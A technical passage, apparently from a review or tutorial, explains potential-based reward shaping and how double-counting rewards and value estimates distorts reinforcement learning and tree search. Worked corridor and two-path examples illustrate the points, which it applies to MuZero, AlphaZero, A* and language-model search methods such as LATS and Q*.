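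Rewarding the agent with V* made standing still in cell 4 of the corridor worth 90. With V* as the potential Φ instead, moving to the goal gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, because the goal has potential 0. Staying gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step.

| Plan in cell 4 | True return | Shaped return with Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 10.0 | 0 |
| Stay once, then leave | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Stay 8 times, then leave | 4.3 | −5.7 |
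| Stay for ever | 0 | −10.0 |

Each plan's shaped return is its true return minus 10, so the gap between the best and the worst plan is 10 again.

### With Φ = V*, the shaped reward is the advantage

When the potential is V*, the average shaped reward for an action is

E[r + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

which is the advantage under the best policy. The best actions therefore have an average reward of 0 and all others a negative one.

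With the shaped reward r + γV*(s') − V*(s), a planner that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. The weight the agent gives to later shaped rewards doesn't matter, because an agent that takes the best action everywhere averages 0 on every step and no policy can average more. With r + γV*(s') alone, the agent delayed once later rewards had a weight above 0.1, and subtracting V*(s) removes that sensitivity. If the environment is random, a single shaped reward can still be positive when the agent happens to land in a good state, since only the average shaped reward equals the advantage.

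Ng, Harada and Russell recommended an estimate of V* as the potential Φ because the optimal values in the shaped problem are then close to zero everywhere, so a learner that starts from zeros has little left to learn. Errors in the estimate can change the one-step planner's choices. In cell 4 it compares 10 for leaving with 0.9 × Φ(4) for staying, so it leaves whenever Φ(4) is below about 11.1. If Φ is within ε of V* in every state, the one-step planner's return is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the optimum, or 18ε for γ = 0.9. A planner that maximises the whole shaped return still acts optimally, however inaccurate Φ is.

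The values of a weaker policy also work as a potential. With the coin-toss values as Φ, an agent that walks right from cell 1 receives shaped rewards of about 0.27, 0.89, 1.69 and 2.88, each equal to the coin-toss advantage of a step right. Their discounted sum is 4.54, the true return of 7.29 minus the coin-toss value of cell 1, so the reward of 10 is still counted once.

### Why no other bonus is safe in every environment

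The necessity half of the theorem concerns a designer who wants a safe bonus F(s,a,s') but knows neither the transitions nor the reward of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to construct, for any F that does not have the potential form, an environment in which the bonus makes a wrong policy the best one.

Suppose first that the bonus F depends on the action, and is larger by Δ for action a than for action b between the same two states. In an environment where both actions lead from the first state to the second, let the true reward be Δ/2 for b and 0 for a. Then b is the better action, but adding F makes a look better by Δ/2.

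Suppose that F depends only on the two states. Choose a reference state z where the agent can stop for good. If F gives a constant bonus k for staying in z, subtract k from F everywhere. This is harmless because a constant bonus of k per step has the potential form, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state. Then define Φ(s) = −F(s,z), which makes Φ(z) = 0. If F has the potential form, this must be its potential, since the bonus for going from s to z is γ × 0 − Φ(s).

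If F does not match this potential, there are states s and s' for which the detour through s' and the direct way to z earn different bonuses:

Δ = F(s,s') + γF(s',z) − F(s,z) ≠ 0

In an environment that offers exactly these two routes from s, give the direct route a true reward of Δ/2 and everything else 0. If Δ is positive, the direct route is truly better by Δ/2, but with the bonus the detour is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the two routes swap roles. (When s and s' are the same state, the detour is a loop, and the same comparison works with the loop repeated for ever.)

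For example, a designer adds a reward of 1 for passing a checkpoint. If the direct road has a true reward of 0.5 and the road past the checkpoint has none, the agent should take the direct road, but the bonus makes it take the road past the checkpoint.

A bonus without the potential form can be harmless in a particular environment, such as one where all routes to a prize have the same length, so the result is narrower than people sometimes assume. Doubling every reward is also harmless, but that bonus depends on the task's own reward. Only the potential form is safe without knowledge of the environment or the task's reward. Bahrpeyma adds that researchers have since found broader classes of safe bonus by assuming more about the bonus or by enlarging the state.

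### Zero potential where the episode ends

The argument that γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero holds only for endless tasks. If the episode stops after T steps, this term stays in the total, and the agent's actions can affect it. Marek Grześ pointed out this problem in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and proposed setting the potential to 0 in every terminal state, which leaves −Φ(s₀), as before.

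If every state, including the goal, has potential −20, the agent in cell 4 receives 12 for leaving and 2 for every step it stays. The rewards for staying add up to 20, so it stays. This is the same failure as adding 2 to every reward. If the goal has potential 0 instead, the final step gives 10 + 0 + 20 = 30, and leaving is again better by 10.

A wrong terminal potential can also make the agent end the episode in the wrong place. Suppose a trapdoor to the left of cell 1 ends the episode with no reward, and a badly trained potential gives it a value of 15. Before subtracting Φ(1), entering the trapdoor from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 and walking to the goal is worth 7.29, so the agent chooses the trapdoor. An error of this size in the potential of any non-terminal state would leave the best policy unchanged.

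A program that cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps has the same problem. If the agent is in cell 4 after ten steps and Φ(4) is 10, the leftover is 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5, and an agent in a cell with a lower potential gets less. If the time limit is part of the task, the potential has to be 0 at the cutoff too.

When the terminal potential is 0, shaping subtracts the previous state's potential from the reward on the last step. Müller and Kudenko (2026) account for this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. In their simulated robot tasks, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A small vision language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a network trained on these choices supplies the potential. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential between 0 and 0.9, so the step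 that reaches the goal gives at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the potential just before the goal were 1.5, that step would give −0.5. The best policy would be the same, but a learner that reached the goal early in training would at first get a negative reward for doing so.

### A proof with the zero at the wrong end

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use the shaping theorem to justify a reward for language models, but their proof does not meet the terminal condition. They train models on questions with checkable answers. A verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and a second model gives the reasoning a quality score q between 0 and 1. The combined reward is

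verifier's score × (1 − α + αq)

with α = 0.2 in the main experiments. A correct response earns between 0.8 and 1, and an incorrect one earns 0. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the verifier's score alone.

The proof treats the quality score as a potential over partly written responses. The shaping terms telescope to γᵀΦ(complete response) − Φ(question). The proof then sets the question's potential to zero, which leaves γᵀΦ(complete response), a term that varies between responses. The 1999 theorem instead requires the complete response's potential to be zero, which removes the term that the policy controls. Zhang and colleagues also give the standard Bellman argument, which works for every token except the last. After the last token, there is no further action value to offset Φ.

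Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough to refute the theorem as stated. The verifier gives each a reward of 1, so writing either is optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first is optimal. A second problem is that the potential is not a function of the current state. It contains a factor that is 1 only if the final answer is correct, which a partly written response does not determine.

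A weaker claim does hold. A policy that is free to choose any response to a question will choose a correct one, because correct responses earn at least 0.8 and incorrect ones earn nothing. But a real model has limited ability and may have to trade accuracy against quality. For example, training on the combined reward favours a style of reasoning that is right 85 per cent of the time with a quality score of 0.9, which earns 0.833 on average, over one that is right 90 per cent of the time with a score of 0.3, which earns 0.774.

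Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof but make the bonus useless in this setting. The training method compares complete responses to the same question by their total reward, and every response would have the same shaping total. The reported gains over the verifier alone, up to 3.9 percentage points, therefore come from a bonus that changes the objective. That change may well be sensible, but the shaping theorem does not cover it.

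### The same discount factor in the bonus and in the return

A designer who thinks of the bonus as "progress" may write Φ(s') − Φ(s) and leave out γ. Splitting this into the correct term and a remainder gives

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The bracketed term does not change which policies are optimal. The remaining term adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to the reward each time the agent arrives in s' or stays there, and no later term cancels it. The accumulated state value in *Robo-Dopamine* comes from this remaining term.

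In cell 4 with Φ = V*, the remainder is 0.1 × 10 = 1 per step of staying, which offsets the −1 from the correct shaping term. Staying for ever and leaving at any time then both have a total of 0, so the best plan ties with the worst. If the potential is 10 per cent too high, leaving now has a total of −1 while staying for ever still has 0, so the agent stays.

A planner that receives r + βγV(s') prefers waiting when βγ is above 1 − γ. Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)V(s') to the reward, which puts the planner exactly at that threshold and causes the tie. The omission is therefore a mild form of adding the value to the reward, and any overestimate in the potential can change the planner's choice.

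If the shaping term uses discount factor γ_F and the return uses γ, the remainder is (γ_F − γ)Φ(s'). When γ_F is smaller than γ, this remainder penalizes the agent each time it enters a state with positive potential. For an undiscounted return, the correct shaping term is Φ(s') − Φ(s). Φ itself can be computed with any discount factor, because the theorem allows any function of the state.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states both conditions, a matching discount and zero terminal potential, and one of the paper's experiments measures the effect of a mismatch. Wu, Wang and Yao trained small neural networks on a guessing game in which the agent must name a hidden target and may first consult noisy tools, each of which carries a penalty. The game is small enough for a program to compute the best policy exactly.

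Networks rewarded only for the final result made the choices closest to the best policy. Networks rewarded at each step for immediate progress, with no credit for later steps, chose much like a planner looking one step ahead. Networks given a potential-based step reward stayed close to the best policy. In this last condition, Wu and colleagues had added a bounded perturbation to the potential, which changed the individual step rewards but cancelled in the total.

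They then kept the progress score fixed and used a discount factor between 0 and 1 to vary how much credit an action received for progress on later steps. At 1, the expected total equals the expected final result plus a constant that the action doesn't affect. Below 1, the discount no longer matches the undiscounted differences in the score. On test situations chosen to separate the two planners, the networks switched from resembling the one-step planner to resembling the best policy between 0.5 and 0.7. The last situation in which the step reward favoured a wrong action disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and increasing the discount factor further made almost no difference. A small mismatch was therefore harmless in this game. How much mismatch is harmless in a task depends on how close its second-best actions are to its best ones, and in cell 4 any mismatch was harmful.

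### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent, in Q-learning, to changing the initial value estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of action values and after each step moves one entry part of the way towards a bootstrapped target, r + γ max Q(s',·). The equivalence is between two learners that go through the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and starts with zeros in its table, while the other receives the plain reward and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

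If the second table is equal to the first plus Φ(s) before a step, the error that drives its update is

r + γ max[Q(s',·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]
= r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a)

The second line is the shaped learner's error, so both entries move by the same amount. The tables therefore still differ by Φ(s) after the step, and by induction they always do. For example, suppose each update moves an entry halfway to its target, Φ(4) is 10, and the agent stays once in cell 4. The shaped learner's entry for staying goes from 0 to −0.5, and the other learner's goes from 10 to 9.5. At the goal, both learners use a future value of 0. This fits the equation only if Φ is 0 there, which is the terminal condition again.

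The two learners also behave alike if adding a constant to every action value in a state doesn't change how they choose actions. This is true if they always pick the action with the largest value, or if they pick it most of the time and a random action otherwise. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute level of the values. A network can't simply start with Φ(s) in each entry, so shaping is one practical way to include the estimate.

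The equivalence shows why this use of a value estimate doesn't double count. The estimate enters as a first guess, and experience replaces it. A bad Φ slows learning, just as a bad starting table does. Müller and Kudenko rely on this when they use a small and often mistaken model to label their images. If the network trained on those labels were used as the reward itself, its errors would become part of the goal.

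If the value estimate used as the potential, Φ(s,a), depends on the action as well as the state, the shaped action values are Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a). Subtracting a different number for each action can change how the actions rank. Also in 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan corrected for this by having the agent add Φ(s,a) back when it chooses an action.

### Potentials that change during learning

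The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. In many current systems, Φ is a network that improves during training, and two papers from 2026 disagree about how far the guarantee still applies. Müller and Kudenko write that policy invariance "still holds" if the potential changes over time, citing Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, say that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly". They train a network to predict how much of a language model's response remains. They discuss using the prediction as a potential and recommend freezing the network first, but they did not run any reinforcement learning with it.

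The 2012 theorem covers a specific form of the shaping term. Write Φₖ for the potential in force at step k. The agent receives

γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

so the arrival uses the version that will still be in force at the next departure. The credit for entering a state and the charge for leaving it are then the same number, and the sum telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) as before, provided that the potentials are bounded and terminal states have potential 0.

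If a program instead uses the version current at departure for both terms, γΦₖ(s') − Φₖ(s), it adds a state's potential under one version when the agent arrives and subtracts it under the next when the agent leaves. Each update between the two leaves a remainder of −γᵏ(Φₖ(sₖ) − Φₖ₋₁(sₖ)) in the total. For instance, an agent steps from cell 3 into cell 4 while the potential is still 0 everywhere, so it receives no credit. Training then raises Φ(4) to 10. When the agent leaves, the shaping term subtracts 10, and the whole walk totals 0 instead of the true return of 9. Standing still in cell 3 also totals 0 if Φ(3) is still 0.

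Müller and Kudenko's program does neither. It stores past steps in a memory, from which the learner draws repeatedly. Each time the potential is retrained, the program recomputes all the stored shaping rewards with the newest version. Bahrpeyma treats this case separately. At any moment, every shaping reward in the memory has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with the same Φ, so the original 1999 theorem applies to that version. Each version therefore has the same best policies as the original task. Müller and Kudenko's conclusion is right for their program, although the theorem they cite describes a different construction. If a program recomputed only the arrival terms and kept the old departure terms, neither theorem would apply.

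The caution in *Length Value Model* is also correct, because the fixed-potential theorem does not cover a single run of experience with a potential that changes during the run. Freezing the potential is sufficient, but a program can also keep updating it if it pairs the terms as Devlin and Kudenko do, or recomputes all of them together.

Neither theorem guarantees smooth learning. When Φ changes, the correct shaped action values in state s shift by the old potential minus the new one. The learner's stored estimates don't shift with them, and they feed into the targets of neighbouring states until further training corrects them. Shaping is also no longer equivalent to choosing starting values, because a starting table cannot contain potentials that the program has yet to learn. Bahrpeyma adds a restriction on what the 2012 theorem covers. The shaped value of a state now depends on the current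 version of Φ, so the shaped task is a Markov decision process only if the state includes the time or whatever else determines that version. If Φ depends on the learner's own parameters, this enlarged state includes them, and a result about the enlarged state does not automatically apply to a policy that depends only on the original state.

### Paying part of the value and shortening the horizon

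Potential-based shaping cancels each payment with a later charge. Ching-An Cheng, Andrey Kolobov and Adith Swaminathan proposed another remedy in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent keeps the payment but discounts the future more steeply to make room for it. Let h be a heuristic, meaning a guess at V* from earlier data or from knowledge of the task, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1. The agent receives

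r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

and uses λγ as its discount factor in place of γ. The Bellman equation of the new problem, for the best policy, is

V(s) = max E[r + (1 − λ)γh(s') + λγV(s')]

The weight γ that V(s') alone had before is now split between two estimates of the return from s', with (1 − λ)γ on h(s') and λγ on V(s'). The λ-return splits its weight between value estimates and later rewards in the same way, so if h is the correct value of the policy, a reward m steps ahead still has a total weight of γᵐ.

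With λ = 0 the agent relies on h for everything after the next step, and with λ = 1 it faces the original problem. For values in between, it needs to plan over roughly 1/(1 − λγ) steps. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan wanted to reduce this number because learning over long horizons takes much more experience. In cell 4, leaving now is worth 10 for any λ. The table shows what staying forever is worth with a correct heuristic and with one that is too high.

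| λ | Horizon 1/(1 − λγ) | Stay for ever, h(4) = 10 | Stay for ever, h(4) = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct heuristic, the agent leaves for every λ, but only because the discount factor is lower. At λ = 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 4.5 for each step it stays, which would add up to 45 with the original discount factor of 0.9.

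As the last column shows, the agent loiters for any λ below about 0.44 when h(4) is 12, whereas a potential of 12 in cell 4 would leave the best policy unchanged. The two remedies are closely related. If the potential-based reward r + γh(s') − h(s), with h equal to 0 in terminal states, is discounted by λγ, the discount factors in the shaping term and the return differ by γ − λγ. The part that does not cancel is (1 − λ)γh(s') per arrival, which is exactly the term that heuristic-guided learning adds to the reward. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan break the matching-discount condition on purpose, accepting a possible bias in exchange for a shorter horizon. There is no bias when h = V*, because the shaped reward is then the advantage and its best policy does not depend on the discount factor.

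Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan also identified a class of imperfect heuristics for which the resulting policy's true return is at least as high as the heuristic's estimate. They call h improvable if in every state some action satisfies E[r + γh(s')] ≥ h(s), so that one step of planning never gives a lower value than h(s). For an improvable h, the best value in the shortened problem is at least h(s) everywhere. Replacing h(s') with that value on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation can't lower the total, so the policy's true return is also at least h(s). The values of any actual policy are improvable, because following the policy for one step already gives equality on average. A heuristic with h(4) = 12 is not improvable, because the best value from one step of planning in cell 4 is 10.8. In this method, an estimate that is too low is much safer than one that is too high. They used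 heuristics of this kind to speed up several learning algorithms in simulated robot control and in procedurally generated games.

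## Path rewards and leaf values in tree search

A planner can also combine rewards with value estimates in a search before the agent acts. Starting from the present state, the root, it uses a model to predict the state each possible action leads to, then repeats this from each of those states, building a tree of possible futures. Most trees are too large to follow to the end of the episode, so the planner stops at certain states, the leaves, and estimates the rewards that would come after them.

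Each path from the root to a leaf has a path reward, which the agent would collect along the way, and a leaf value, which estimates the return after the leaf. For a path of n steps, the search adds the discounted rewards along the path to γⁿ times the leaf value. This sum is the n-step return with imagined rewards in place of observed ones. It counts each reward once as long as the leaf value covers only rewards after the leaf.

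Take a tree with two paths of two steps each, and let γ be 1.

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Value of the middle state | Leaf value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Path A earns a reward of 5 and ends at a leaf with value 4, for a total of 9. Path B earns 0 and ends at a leaf with value 10, so B is better by 1. A planner that compared only path rewards would choose A. One that compared only leaf values would choose B, but it would still choose B if A's first reward were raised to 4, which would bring A's total to 11 and make A the better path.

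### Four ways to count the same reward twice

The next table shows what happens to the two scores when the terms overlap.

| What the program adds up | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path reward and return still to come | 9 | 10 | B |
| Path reward and a forecast of the whole episode | 14 | 10 | A |
| Path reward and a leaf value that includes the reward for entering the leaf | 12 | 10 | A |
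| Path reward and the value of every state on the path | 16 | 20 | B |
| One forecast of the whole episode, used as both terms | 18 | 20 | B |

If a designer trains a network to predict a game's final score from a screen that shows the current score, its prediction at a leaf covers the whole episode, including the path reward. The network correctly predicts 9 at A's leaf and 10 at B's, and the planner could choose by these predictions alone. Adding the path reward counts A's 5 twice. The designer can fix this by leaving out the path reward or by subtracting it from the prediction before adding it.

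An overlap reverses the choice between two paths when the worse path's double-counted reward exceeds the better path's by more than the true gap between the paths. Here the excess is 5 and the true gap is 1.

Counting a single reward twice can be enough to change which option the search chooses. Suppose the leaf evaluator uses the convention that a state's value includes the reward for being there, but the search already counts that reward on the step into the leaf. A's leaf value is then 3 + 4 = 7, and the extra 3 is larger than the true gap of 1.

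Adding the value of every state on the path happens to leave B ahead, but the score now depends on how many states each path contains. If A begins with an extra idle step that gives no reward, its true score is still 9, but the path has another state with value 9, so the sum rises from 16 to 25 and A beats B. This is the same mistake as treating V as reward, but in the search. If a program needs a number for every step, it can add r + V(s') − V(s) instead. The intermediate values then cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so with a root value of 10 the totals are −1 for A and 0 for B.

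Some searches have only one score, a rating of the path so far, and may use it as both path reward and leaf value. If the rating forecasts the return of the whole episode, this doubles the forecast, which doesn't change the ranking by itself but can when the sum includes another term. Suppose the forecasts are 9 for path A and 10 for path B, and B has a separate fuel penalty of 1.5. The correct totals are 9 for A and 8.5 for B, but doubling the forecasts gives 18 and 18.5. If the rating measures only what the path has achieved so far, which is 5 for A and 0 for B, the search has no forecast and will miss the 10 beyond B's leaf.

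### The backup in MuZero

DeepMind's program MuZero learns its own model of a game and then searches in it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) applied it to three board games and 57 Atari video games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Many video games award points during play, so the search needs both terms of the sum, the rewards along the path and the value at the leaf.

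The learned model predicts reward and value separately. For each imagined step, one function returns the reward for that step and the next internal state. Another function takes that state and returns its value and a probability for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues define the value as the expected discounted reward after the state, so it excludes the reward for entering it. They train the reward output on observed rewards and the value output on a return that starts one step later. If the outputs match their targets, no reward is counted in both the path reward and the leaf value.

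A search consists of many simulations, 50 per search in the Atari games and 800 in the board games. Each one goes through three stages:

1. *Selection.* The program walks down the existing tree from the root. At each state it picks the action with the highest sum of its mean value so far and a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried.
2. *Expansion.* When it steps out of the existing tree, it calls the model for the reward of that last step, the new state, and that state's value v. The new state is the leaf.
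3. *Backup.* It goes back up the path and computes, for each state on it, the return from that state.

With l for the number of steps to the leaf, the return from the state at step k is

Gᵏ = rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rₗ + γˡ⁻ᵏv

On path A this gives G² = 4 at the leaf, G¹ = 3 + 4 = 7 at the middle state and G⁰ = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 at the root. Each state's estimate includes only the rewards that come after it, plus the leaf value once. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), a study of how much MuZero depends on its search, describes the result as one bootstrapped estimate of the return that combines reward and value.

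The program then averages these returns over simulations. If N earlier simulations went through an action and had mean Q, a new return G changes the mean to (N × Q + G)/(N + 1). If a second simulation through A goes deeper and finds a total of 8 from the root, the mean for A becomes 8.5. Visiting a path again therefore refines its estimate without adding the new return to the old one.

In the printed formulas, Schrittwieser and colleagues store Gᵏ on the step that leads into state k, but Gᵏ begins with the reward after that state. Read literally, this gives 7 for choosing A at the root, which omits the reward of 2 earned on that step. The comparison needs rₖ + γGᵏ, or 2 + 7 = 9. If A's first reward were 4, A would be the better path, but the literal formula would still give 7 for A and 10 for B, so the search would favour B. This may only be a matter of notation, since the program also stores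 each step's reward and can add it when it compares actions. Even read literally, the formula leaves out a reward rather than counting one twice.

*OptionZero* (2025), an extension of MuZero that can also plan with several moves bundled into one, gives the update with the same indices but computes the rewards between two states differently. It takes the discounted reward from the root to the leaf, subtracts the discounted reward from the root to state k, and divides by γᵏ. On path A with γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 2 up to the middle state and 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 up to the leaf, so the reward in between is 2.7/0.9 = 3. Without the subtraction, the return from the middle state would include a reward that the agent had already received.

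MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game, because the learned model isn't given the rules. In training, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore treat the final state as one that the agent never leaves, and a win in a board game as a reward on the last move. The final state must then have a value of 0, or a search that adds the last move's reward would count the win twice.

### Games that are scored only at the end

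AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor at DeepMind, plays board games using their true rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train its network to predict the outcome of the game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. No move before the last is rewarded, and there is no discounting. The path reward is therefore always 0, and a forecast of the whole game's return equals a forecast of the return still to come. The search can average leaf values without adding path rewards to them.

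At the end of a game, AlphaZero replaces the network's estimate with the actual result, so the outcome is not counted twice. If it added the result to the estimate instead, a certain win would score 2.

A designer could bring the problem back by rewarding captured pieces during the search. Winning a queen along the path already raises the chance of winning at the leaf, so adding nine points for the capture would count its benefit twice. According to Silver and colleagues, the conventional chess engine Stockfish evaluates a leaf with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, including the material on the board. That sum already reflects every capture on the path, so the engine correctly passes leaf evaluations up the tree without adding captures to them.

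### Remaining cost in A*

The A* algorithm, published by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael in 1968, searches for the cheapest route to a goal. It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored and ranks each state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the path from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the cheapest remaining cost from n to the goal. The algorithm next explores the state with the lowest f and stops when that state is the goal.

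The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard conditions on h. h is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost, in which case A* finds a lowest-cost route whenever a route exists. It is consistent if h(n) ≤ c(n,n') + h(n') for every next state n', where c is the cost of the step. The exact remaining cost satisfies this inequality with equality for the best next state, which is the Bellman equation for costs with γ = 1.

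If the numbers in the two-path tree are costs, A is now the better route, with a cost of 5 so far and 4 to go, for a total of 9. But if a programmer gives A* an estimate of the whole route's cost instead of the remaining cost, A's score becomes 5 + 9 = 14. B's score becomes 10, so the search explores B first.

A* still returns a cheapest route with this mistake, as long as h never overestimates the remaining cost. The faulty score is g + (g + h) = 2g + h, which ranks states in the same order as g + h/2, and h/2 doesn't overestimate either. But the search does more work. It follows B until g has grown enough to push the score on that route above 14, then goes back to A. It reaches the goal through A with a score of 18, before it would accept the route through B at 20.

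The recovery depends on searching all the way to the goal, where no forecast remains. MuZero has to choose a move while most of its scores still depend on forecasts, so an overlap at the leaves can change which move it chooses. A* doesn't recover from every overlap either. Suppose h includes the cost of the step into n, even at the goal. A route that costs 10 with a last step of 1 then scores 11, and A* prefers it to a route that costs 9 with a last step of 3, which scores 12. h has to be 0 at the goal, just as the value of a terminal state has to be 0.

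### Step scores and forecasts in language-model search

Several groups have applied tree search to language models, where the state is the question and the reasoning steps so far, and an action is the next step. A score for a partial solution may describe how good the steps are or how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. Wei and colleagues note that rewards and value estimates play different roles in searching for an answer and in training a model, and that the distinction "remains underdefined". Whether the reward and value terms overlap therefore depends on what each paper's scores measure.

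*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS. In *Q\** (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues named their planner after the optimal action value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a general procedure for the same kind of search.

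| Search | Score for the steps | Forecast at the leaf | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP, math and logic | Ratings of single steps | None, simulates to the end | Best average rating |
| LATS | None | Model's rating and agreement among samples | Weighted average, then averaged with final rewards |
| Q* planner, school math | Lowest rating of any step so far | Chance of a correct answer | Sum |
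| Q* planner, competition math | 0 | Chance of a correct answer | Forecast only |
| Q* planner, Python | −0.5 if the code so far has a token error | Chance of passing the tests | Sum |
| *Hitchhiker's Guide* | None before the answer | Share of simulated completions that are correct | Average |

As in AlphaZero, the recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rewards only finished answers, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that it ends in a correct answer. If 8 of 10 simulated completions are correct, the estimated value is 0.8, and there is no path reward to add.

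LATS also has no rewards before the end. When the search creates a new state, a language model rates the solution so far, and a second score measures how often the model proposes the same action when sampled repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues combine the two with weights λ and 1 − λ, setting λ to 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the task. Because the weights sum to one, the combination does not count the partial solution twice, even though both scores assess it. When a simulation reaches an end, the program averages the final reward into the value of every state on the path. A state that starts at 0.6 and then leads to a success with reward 1 has a value of 0.8 after that simulation, whereas adding the reward would have given 1.6.

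An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also suggests how much doubling a score could reduce accuracy. LATS selects states by value plus w times an exploration bonus, so doubling every value in the tree would have the same effect on selection as halving w. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, LATS answered 63 per cent correctly with w = 1 and 55 per cent with w = 0.5. A difference of eight questions is weak evidence, but it shows how a doubled score can matter even when the ranking of the values stays the same.

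RAP has no leaf value. It simulates each path to an end or to a depth limit, then computes Q for each step from the rewards that follow. In the math tasks, the reward for a step combines the model's rating of how helpful a sub-question is with how consistently the model answers it. Q is the highest average reward per step among the paths tried. This average counts each step once, but it isn't a return, which is a sum. Two steps rated 0.9 have an average of 0.9 and a sum of 1.8. Adding a third step rated 0.6 lowers the average to 0.8 but raises the sum to 2.4. Hao and colleagues chose the average to account for the effect of path length on the reward.

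Their experiments with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required arrangement, are less clear. One of the two rewards grows with the number of goal conditions that the new state meets. If the program sums this reward over steps, it counts a condition that is met early and stays met again at every later step, like the cumulative progress score in *ViStep-RL*. Hao and colleagues write only that Q aggregates the future rewards and don't give the rule for this task, so the paper doesn't show whether this repetition occurs. They also give a very large reward for meeting all the conditions, so a complete plan scores higher than one that collects partial credit.

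On Blocksworld, RAP solved 46 per cent of the problems when its only reward was the probability that the language model assigned to each action, and 88 per cent with the progress reward added. But the progress reward can also mislead the search for a while. In one problem, RAP first put the orange block on the red one, which met one condition but blocked another. Later simulations found a plan that met both.

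The Q* planner comes closest to the A* formula. It ranks partial solutions by f = g + λh, where g summarises the steps so far and h is the best estimated action value among a few possible next steps. Wang, Deng and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments. They define the task's reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, so the path reward before the end is 0 and the correct score is h alone. The g in their formula is an additional rating on a different scale.

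For the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test set, g comes from a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step of a solution. Wang, Deng and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps, and used the lowest score on the path as g. The two terms partly overlap, because a wrong step lowers both this score and the chance of a correct answer, but they come from separately trained models and measure different things.

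The sum can still change the search's priorities. A partial solution with g = 0.9 and h = 0.5 scores 1.4 and ranks ahead of one with g = 0.6 and h = 0.7, which scores 1.3, even though the second is more likely to lead to a correct answer. If h were exact, adding g could only make the choice worse. When h is learned and imperfect, g can provide useful extra information. On GSM8K, the planner answered 78.8 per cent of questions correctly with h alone and 80.8 per cent with both terms, a gain of about 26 of the 1,319 test questions. The experiment gives no sign that the overlap did harm, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the extra information from any harm caused by adding it this way.

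In the Python tasks, g is a penalty for code that the tokenizer (the program that splits code into its basic symbols) can't process, often because a bracket is still open. Wang, Deng and colleagues apply the penalty only to the latest state, so it disappears once the model closes the bracket. Summing it over states would have penalized the same open bracket again at every step.

Their general framework allows both a sum of step scores and process reward models trained on final correctness. Combining them would add up the values of all the states on the path. If every partial solution has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a correct answer, a four-step solution scores 3.2 and an eight-step solution scores 6.4, although both are equally promising. None of the reported experiments uses this combination.

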